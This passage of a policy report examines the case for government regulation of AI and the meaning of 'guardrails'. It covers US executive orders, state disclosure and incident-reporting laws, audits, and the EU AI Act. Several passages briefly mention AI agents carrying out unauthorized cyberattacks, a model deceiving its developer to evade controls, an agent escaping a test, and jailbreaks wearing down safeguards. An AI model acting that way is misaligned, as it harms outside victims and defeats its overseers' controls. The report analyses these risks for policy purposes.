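# Government regulation of AI: the case for guardrails and its limits

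## The argument and its five premises

Government regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of law to limit how companies build, test, sell and run AI systems. The European Union has a general AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to the largest developers. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, and whether it should is now a leading dispute in American technology policy. People who want regulation often say AI needs "guardrails". The word covers any limit meant to stop AI from causing harm, from a filter inside a chatbot to a legal power to take a model off the market. The argument here concerns one kind of guardrail, the public rule, which is a requirement that a government sets and backs with law.

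Supporters of regulation usually start with how fast AI is advancing. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, contrasted the AI of two years earlier, best known for research help and image generation, with current models that solve long problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 cite this rapid growth as their reason to act.

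Speed alone does not justify a law, but Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, gave further reasons in the Washington Examiner essay *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026). Thayer pointed to children in harmful relationships with chatbots, threats to national security, and the influence over public debate held by the few firms that control the strongest models. Thayer argued that companies pursuing profit will not reliably protect the public from these problems and that "the market will not correct these issues on its own." Thayer proposed targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, but did not explain who in government would apply them, or with what skills.

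That gap is common in statements of the case, and it is easier to see with every step written out:

1. AI can seriously harm people outside the company that makes it.
2. Existing checks give companies too little reason to prevent this.
3. Some public rules would reduce the harm.
4. Governments can write and enforce those rules well enough.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, including the risk that the power is misused.

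The conclusion is that governments should set public rules for AI.

Premises 1 and 2 describe an externality, which is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if a stranger uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear the losses. Under premise 2, companies face some checks, including lawsuits, lost customers, criminal law, and voluntary commitments that no law obliges them to keep, but these are not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) provides one ground for this claim. It argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" alone, without verifiable evidence. Customers who cannot check a product cannot easily punish its maker for carelessness.

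Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but a rule that would work in competent hands can still fail because the agency in charge has no engineers. Premise 5 covers the downsides of even a working rule: delayed products, lost investment, a weaker position against foreign rivals, and the risk that officials use the power for their own ends.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If AI harmed only its makers and willing customers, contracts could deal with most of the harm. If existing checks already worked, a new rule would add paperwork without improving safety. If no rule reduced the harm, or no government could run the rule that did, the harm would continue despite the law. And a rule could prevent real harm but have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. A false premise would not prove regulation wrong, since people can support it for other reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders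 of Vermont, for instance, wants the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Sanders reasons that AI grew out of the public's own writing, art and online posts, which doesn't depend on AI hurting anyone.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 must also be true of the same rule. Showing that one rule works, another is enforceable and a third is cheap does not make a case for regulation. For example, requiring a licence for every frontier model might prevent the most harm but also be the hardest rule for an agency to run well. A duty to publish a safety plan is much easier to enforce but may change little.

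Accepting all five premises also does not settle which rules to adopt. Premise 3 covers only "some" rules, and people who agree on everything else disagree strongly over which ones. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft national framework for AI. Roll Call reported that a House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues, refused to support it, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", though Lieu said he agreed with Trahan about the urgency. Labor and civil-liberties groups objected that the draft would pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. By September other bipartisan bills were competing with the draft, and none had enough support to pass.

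### The basic terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are sometimes called "frontier labs" (Fortune, 2026). Because the most capable models keep changing, a law has to specify which ones it covers. Parts of the EU's AI Act and of the Biden administration's order on AI did so by the computing power used to train a model, a measure that David Beier and Mark MacCarthy call arbitrary in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses skill at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides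 which models qualify, with the help of classified tests.

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. This matters for regulation because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's dangerous advice does harm only if a person acts on it.

A safeguard is a technical limit inside an AI product, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, sometimes through clever wording alone. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard intervened. The difference matters because a jailbreak is dangerous only if the model has the skill, so testers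 sometimes want to test a model without its safeguards. Under agreements of May 2026, developers may give the US government models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

A regulator is a public body with legal power over an industry, such as the power to demand documents, impose fines or forbid a sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American body that evaluates frontier models, has no such power, so a company could decline to hand over a model without breaking any CAISI rule. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super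 Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

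Public rules also differ in whether they act before harm, as licences and mandatory tests do, or after it, as lawsuits, fines and prosecutions do. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites an ancient example of the second kind. Under the Code of Hammurabi, if a building collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was executed. Such a rule takes little expertise to run, since no inspector has to understand masonry before construction. It works through fear of the penalty, so it is weak against a company that could never pay for the damage or a culprit nobody can trace. It also comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. A rule that acts before harm can prevent the first disaster, but it requires somebody to examine a model and judge correctly what it might do. Much of the dispute over premise 4 is about whether government has people who can do this.

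### US policy since 2023

Federal policy has changed direction more than once in three years. The Senate held hearings and forums on AI in 2023, and on October 30 of that year President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. In June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". An order of December 2025 sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws, as the law firm Lathrop GPM recounted. Government testing then became central to policy again. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which MeriTalk reported it had renegotiated to fit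 the new administration's priorities. That same month Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models, telling reporters that it might hinder America's lead over China. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, traced the abandoned draft partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for public release. Trump signed a revised text, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Developers may now give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House finished the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 29 six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities,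 which includes outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The pact's text describes it as "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking it.

### Who disputes which premise

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI governance. Members of Congress also share concerns about AI but differ on how to address them. Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that fears of human extinction are overstated. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", but he acknowledged in his June order that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. The camps disagree mainly about the other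 four premises.

Supporters of binding federal law, such as Beier and MacCarthy, accept all five premises. Beier and MacCarthy place pure self-regulation somewhere between "naïveté and hubris", and they want Congress to require a licence for every frontier model, based on audits by outside, non-government bodies. The scheme would at first cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They also attach a condition to premise 5. Unless Congress limits the president's power to stop models through export controls, they argue, the executive will ignore the new law and follow its own short-term aims. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published two months before the new Congress, lent that worry some support. It said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

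Defenders of light regulation mostly attack premise 4. The City Journal essay agrees that AI needs regulating but says there is "no one in government that can or should try to figure that out." It proposes that the industry write its own rules, and it cites the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that legal texts go out of date faster than the technology they govern. But the essay's model is FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency, and the essay proposes that Congress give an AI equivalent real enforcement powers. The proposal therefore still depends on a government able to tell whether the industry's body is doing its job. Speaker Johnson goes further and disputes premise 2. In September he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*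 (2026) reported. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the September pact as in many ways a positive step but found that it left other questions open.

People who want existing law applied first also dispute premise 2, but for nearly the opposite reason. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, ask why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". They distrust the companies. They suspect that the talk of a slowdown may have more to do with money troubles at Anthropic and OpenAI than with safety, and that the firms' plans to set standards together could lead to a cartel. Trump, from the political right, has made a similar claim about the law, posting that the government already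 has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If that is right, Congress may have little to add. But someone must still enforce the old laws against a new technology, so the doubts about government's ability in premise 4 apply to this camp as well.

The last camp wants development paused. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Sanders has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A pause is a public rule, so its supporters accept the general conclusion. They disagree with the supporters of licences and audits about premise 3, since the case for a pause is strongest if no milder rule would make advanced AI safe enough. Sanders's own position is less consistent, because the plan for public ownership would pay dividends as the AI companies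 grew, which assumes that they keep building. Johnson objects under premise 5 that the United States would lose its edge to China during a pause. A pause would also raise the difficulties of premise 4, because officials would have to find out whether the companies had really stopped.

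## What the word "guardrail" means

In debates about AI, "guardrail" has four main meanings. It can mean a safeguard inside a product, such as a chatbot's filter, or a company's own policy, such as a decision not to release a model until it passes certain tests. It can also mean a public rule, or an institutional limit on people who hold power, as when courts restrain a president or an independent board restrains a chief executive.

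Many writers don't distinguish between these senses. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), a proposal for how organizations should manage their AI, defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" on what AI does. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer quoted in McGill University's *Guardrails can help ensure safe, fair and transparent AI* (2025), defines them even more broadly as "systems, norms and checks". *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes a clearer distinction, listing voluntary codes, technical standards and prompt filters as separate types.

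The looser definitions make agreement look easier than it is. A senator and a chief executive can both say that AI needs guardrails when the senator means a law and the executive means a filter. The looser definitions can also lead people to conclude wrongly that companies' existing filters meet the demand for laws.

### From roads to AI

Merriam-Webster dates the word *guardrail* to 1860 and defines it as a protective railing, especially along a dangerous stretch of highway. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Guardrail Basics* (2015), a guardrail is there to shield "a motorist who has left the roadway". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guardrail 101* explains that a car leaving the road would ideally come to rest without hitting anything, and that barriers belong where a steep slope, a tree or a bridge pier makes this impossible. Guardrails are also hazards themselves,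 and crashes in which cars and light trucks struck one accounted for about 0.8 percent of the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013.

Political writers later borrowed the word for limits on rulers. Early in Donald Trump's first presidency, Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt wrote in The New Republic that two unwritten norms had served as "the guardrails of American democracy" for most of the twentieth century. These were accepting rivals as legitimate and forbearance, which means not using every legal power to the full. *The Crisis of American Democracy*, an essay from the American Federation of Teachers, calls these norms "soft guardrails". No court enforces them, so they fail when politicians stop respecting them.

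Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger (2024), in *Guardrails*, use the word still more broadly, for all the outside influences on a person's decisions, including social norms, laws and technology. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reviewed the book for *Science*. Bryson's blog post, also titled *Guardrails*, includes the paragraphs that the journal cut and stresses the book's point that guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over them or move them, and that good ones are rooted in society's institutions. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also dispute the idea that technology should take over where human judgment fails. This kind of guardrail is nearly the reverse of what an engineer wants from a safety filter, which is supposed to leave the user no choice.

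Bryson had expected a different book because guardrails on chatbots were "all the rage" by late 2023. Both the product sense and the legal sense of the word have spread since then. Merriam-Webster's recent examples include a September 2025 article about parental controls on YouTube and another from the same day about AI bills awaiting a governor's signature.

### The argument for leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania and computer scientist Colton Crum of the University of Notre Dame argue that the guardrail metaphor leads lawmakers toward the wrong kind of rule. They note that a road barrier is fixed. Its closest legal equivalent is a bright-line rule, which specifies what a company must do, what it must not do, or what result its product must achieve. One of their examples is the EU AI Act's standard for the statistical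 properties of the data used to train certain AI tools.

Whoever installs a guardrail also has to know where the road goes, and a regulator who writes a fixed rule has to know in advance which actions and results are the right ones. Coglianese and Crum think this is unrealistic for AI. A film recommender, a self-driving car and a general-purpose chatbot have little in common, all of them keep changing, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, is meant to prevent discrimination, but a model can still pick up racial patterns from zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may make it harder for developers to notice. Rigid rules could also block good uses that nobody has thought of yet.

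Finally, a guardrail protects drivers without anyone attending it, but Coglianese and Crum argue that AI needs continuous attention from the managers and engineers responsible for it, because new uses and faults appear after release. They therefore prefer the image of a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but works only while a person holds the other end. They would put this into law through management-based regulation, in which a company must write, follow and update its own risk plan, and others check it.

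Their case against relying mainly on rigid rules is convincing, but their case against the metaphor is weaker, because real guardrails don't fit their description very well. A highway engineer needs to know where the cliff is but doesn't need to predict where each driver is going. Officials also have to keep checking barriers after installing them. Federal policy calls for crash-tested designs, and the Federal Highway Administration published its guide to guardrails while it was reassessing the safety of a widely discussed end piece, the ET-Plus. A lawmaker who took the comparison literally would pick out a few severe hazards, test the barriers and keep inspecting them.

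Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. They suggest that a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to commit self-harm. They think an AI braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. They acknowledge that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses outright, including "social scoring" by governments. They say leashes and some guardrails "need not be entirely mutually exclusive". The remaining dispute is over how many risks suit a fixed rule.

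A fixed rule works best for an outcome that is harmful whatever technology produces it. Objections to a government scoring its citizens have little to do with how the software works, so a new kind of model won't make a ban obsolete. Handing out a working recipe for a nerve agent is another plausible candidate. Unfair treatment in hiring is harder to address with a fixed rule, since what counts as unfair depends on the job, the applicants and the data.

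Even a stable prohibition may be impossible to enforce perfectly with software. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter on its output can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only when the policy is "decidable". A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always tell correctly whether a given text breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a program can search for each phrase. But no algorithm can work out in advance what every program will do, so a rule against code that does damage when run is undecidable. Under such a rule, any filter that catches everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

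The proof gives no minimum error rate, so a filter can still work well in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs specify how many errors it tolerates, in what use and against what kind of attacker. Exact enforcement is sometimes possible elsewhere in the system. If a monitor can check and block every action before an AI agent takes it, it can reliably enforce a rule against a listed set of actions, such as deleting a particular database. A legal ban can also be worth having without a perfect filter. The law forbids fraud even though no machine can prevent all of it, and relies on punishment for the rest.

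The weak point of a leash is the person holding it. Coglianese and Crum describe the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to supervise the supervisor. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes this criticism of approaches like theirs. It argues that companies' expertise is necessary but insufficient, partly because firms lack independence and cannot define the relevant harms by themselves.

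Metaphors can also have less influence than people assume. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons for AI, cites a 2011 experiment on crime policy. Most participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended policing and punishment. So did a smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus", though that group gave more weight to public-health measures. Replacing "guardrail" with "leash" would probably have a similarly limited effect on opinion.

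*Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* recounts a debate among staff at the digital agency dxw over whether to drop the word "guardrail". Critics said that many AI guardrails amount to a polite instruction in a prompt, which creates an illusion of safety. Defenders replied that physical barriers fail too and that the term is already established. Both sides agreed that being open about what a control can and cannot do matters more than the choice of word.

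### Five questions to ask of a guardrail

Whatever people call a limit, five questions help to show what it does:

1. Who sets it?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Who can check it?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Who can remove it?

This test is the report's own, though Amer and colleagues similarly ask policymakers who can question and repair a system. The case for regulation is about restraining companies, so the test is whether a limit works as an outside check on the company. A limit passes if it binds the company, someone independent can see whether the company complied, the company suffers some consequence for a breach, and the company can't remove the limit alone. The first question isn't marked pass or fail, but it bears on whether the limit is legitimate. A limit that fails the test may still prevent harm.

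| Supposed guardrail | Who sets it | Whom it binds | Who can check it | What follows a breach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filter | The company | Users and the model | Outsiders can probe it, but only the company sees its workings | A repair, or a closed account | The company |
| Company safety framework | The company | Its own staff | The company and anyone it lets in | Bad publicity | The company |
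| Unpublished voluntary testing | The White House | Companies that choose to take part | Officials and those companies | No legal penalty | The White House; a company can also leave |
| Disclosure law with fines | A legislature | The developers it covers | The public and a regulator, in part | A fine | A legislature or a court |
| Threat of lawsuits | Legislatures and courts | Anyone legally responsible for a harm | A court, after the harm | Damages | A legislature, by granting immunity |
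| Ban | A legislature or regulator | Whoever the law names | A regulator, if it can detect the conduct | A penalty or forced withdrawal | The body that set it, or a court |

The chatbot filter fails as an outside check because the company imposes it on other people and can switch it off. It may also miss a lot. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out that filters have to run on every request, so companies generally choose cheap and fast methods such as matching words. These methods miss medical advice that is wrong but sounds plausible. The three work for a company that sells AI risk services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the Knight essay also notes that long conversations can wear down a model's safety training.

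Critics of the industry worry that a company left to control its own filters will weaken any that drive away customers. Mills (2024) worries instead that companies with unrestricted authority to decide what counts as misuse will restrict their users too much. If Congress required the crisis-hotline response that Coglianese and Crum describe, the same software would become a way to comply with a public rule, and the company could no longer remove it at will.

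A company safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It fails most clearly on the last question, because a firm that dislikes a test result can rewrite the framework. Its defenders can fairly reply that a published promise gives customers, employees and perhaps courts something to hold the company to. The value of that promise depends on whether any of them can find out that the company broke it.

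The White House's unpublished testing scheme for frontier models contains less that anyone could be held to. Officials announced on August 3, 2026 that the tests were final but did not say how the government would report results or what it would measure, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that there was no public start date. Officials also cannot use the June order to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

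Keeping the test questions secret has some merit, because a company that knows them can train a model to pass, and details of a hacking test could help hackers. Officials may also learn things from the tests that they otherwise could not. But the questions can stay secret even if the scheme discloses who took part and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme restrains anyone. The pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September is better in this respect. The president published it, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes, so outsiders can at least compare the companies' conduct with their promises.

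A government can also easily stop voluntary testing. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, then reversed the request in October.

A disclosure law that makes developers publish a safety framework and fines those who fail to follow it passes the test, with a reservation. A company can no longer drop its framework entirely, but if it still writes the contents, it can promise very little and keep its word. Supporters would answer that publication exposes a weak plan to criticism and comparison. Sceptics would call this a guardrail on honesty only. Much depends on whether the regulator can inspect the company or has to trust what it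 publishes.

The threat of lawsuits counts as a guardrail where a victim can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay. Tracing the harm is often difficult. Coglianese and Crum discuss a 14-year-old girl in London whose suicide a coroner linked partly to content that social media algorithms had recommended, and they caution that the exact cause in any one case is hard to establish. Some people would not call liability a guardrail, because it acts only after the damage. Others would, because companies take care to avoid having to pay. Both views are reasonable, and they lead to different estimates of how constrained AI companies are now.

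A ban passes most clearly on paper, but whether it passes in practice depends on what it forbids. A regulator can easily see whether a company still offers a chatbot to the public, as Italy's data protection authority could when it barred ChatGPT in 2023. Secret training of a forbidden model would be much harder to detect. Coglianese and Crum suggest in a footnote that a complete ban is closer to a roadblock than a guardrail, because it stops traffic altogether. Supporters of a pause might accept that description and say that the road ahead is unsafe. The power to impose a ban also needs limits, so the questions about checking and removal apply to the government as well. A company or a citizen must be able to find out why officials imposed a ban and ask a court to lift it.

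## Kinds of public rule and what each asks of a regulator

The case for regulation depends on there being at least one rule that would reduce harm and that a government could run. The candidates range from voluntary tests to laws that ban a product. This section takes them in order of how tightly they limit a company, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to run. A regulator can catch a banned app by downloading it, but to run a voluntary test of a frontier model it needs engineers who understand both hacking and the model.

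### Voluntary testing and the White House route

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, is the main American example of voluntary testing. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials early access and help them choose which trusted partners get the model next. The final order cut the access period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Defense One (2026). The order's most direct legal force is against criminals, because it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Federal Register).

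The order requires nothing of developers, but officials have to build a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattacks, decide what score makes a model dangerous, and guard developers' secrets against thieves and careless insiders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government suits this work because it has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no company can match. OpenAI has reason to praise federal skills because it wants a federal framework, but its point about secrets is sound. Those resources would help much less in regulating how chatbots affect teenagers.

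The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. The public therefore knows about the scheme mostly from the June order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so they know more than the public about how the government will judge them. Taking part is voluntary, but the government can pressure companies in other ways, including through export controls, which it used against an Anthropic model in June.

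On September 29 the president signed another order, and six AI companies signed a separate accord with the White House. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the government's term for AI to "Super Intelligence". None of the order's terms reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) puts a duty on an AI company. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. Until it does, statutes keep their own definitions. The main House bill on frontier models, *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan, 2026), still uses "AI" and takes its definition from a 2020 law. The new usage could cause confusion, because campaigners who want to ban "superintelligence" do not mean all AI systems, while a federal document may now use the term for all of them.

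The accord is the "morally binding" pact described earlier, and it goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
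2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the four layers gives a government body a role. The reported terms include no deadline, no minimum standard for the auditor and no duty to publish the findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start". The administration seemed more satisfied. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president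 praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the weakest kind of mandatory rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists some of the framework's contents, including who inside the company is responsible, how the company protects the files of unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, with a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk.

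The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes a chatbot that harms children one at a time, however many it harms in total.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and imposes broadly similar duties.

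A clerk can check whether a company has posted a framework. Someone with more training has to judge whether it covers the required subjects in meaningful detail. The hardest task is finding out whether the company did what it promised in the framework, since the evidence is in internal test results, emails and computer logs. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator can prove such a statement false only with evidence from another source. An attorney general's office is good at getting documents and questioning witnesses, but it is less likely to have anyone who can tell from a model's test results that the testers asked the wrong questions.

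California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. A very large developer could treat such a fine as a minor expense. Proof that it lied about safety would probably cost it more, through lost customers, nervous investors and lawsuits.

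The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

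### Incident reporting

An incident report describes what has actually gone wrong, which a company's framework can only anticipate. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to the public. New York will allow 72 hours. In the House, the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days from discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also make the Commerce Department pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

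The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official summary of the House bill, lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, or their theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed for this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

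California's list is similar, but it counts loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The House bill, as summarized, would count that as a loss of control. California would require the developer to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deception.

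A company must also interpret these words before it reports anything. Engineers who find that an agent has hidden its actions have to decide whether that was deception or a bug, and whether the risk rose "materially". The regulator needs enough skill to challenge that decision and enough staff to find the one urgent report among many trivial ones. Moran's bill would have Commerce set the reporting thresholds together with developers and other experts. That would help the department with technical detail, but it would also give companies a say in which of their own failures they must report.

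A company can be fined for failing to report an incident, but only if someone outside the company learns of it, most likely from an employee. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower protections in the longer draft it came from. Employees could use the confidential channel the bill would create for reports from the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs. Restoring the protections would improve the bill at little expense and require almost no technical skill from the regulator.

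### Required audits

Illinois goes further than California and New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Each developer must hire an outside auditor, open its records and let the auditor report what it finds.

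In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, which a careful outsider can often do from records. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the plan is good enough, which requires a view of what good practice is. The FRONTIER Act would use both, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill. Large developers would need a third party with basic competence to certify that they comply with their chosen framework. Only very large developers would need a specially licensed verifier to judge whether their internal safety practices are adequate.

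Under such a scheme, the government has to choose and supervise the people who examine the models, but it does not need to examine every model itself. The House bill would give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and write rules for licensing the verifiers. That is very little time for an office that does not exist yet. Lax licensing would let a company buy a certificate from a weak auditor, which would add paperwork without making the public safer.

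The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal proposal that relies on private assessors and questions whether a market for them is worth building. It counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent. With so few companies to examine, one well-staffed public team may be simpler than a licensing system. The argument weakens if the number of developers grows or the government cannot hire the team.

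The EU applies a related method to what it calls high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a medical device. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and go through a "conformity assessment" before sale. In some cases an outside body does the assessment, but many providers may do it themselves. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it cited the late arrival of technical standards for measuring compliance, which were unfinished when lawmakers passed the requirements.

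### A duty of care

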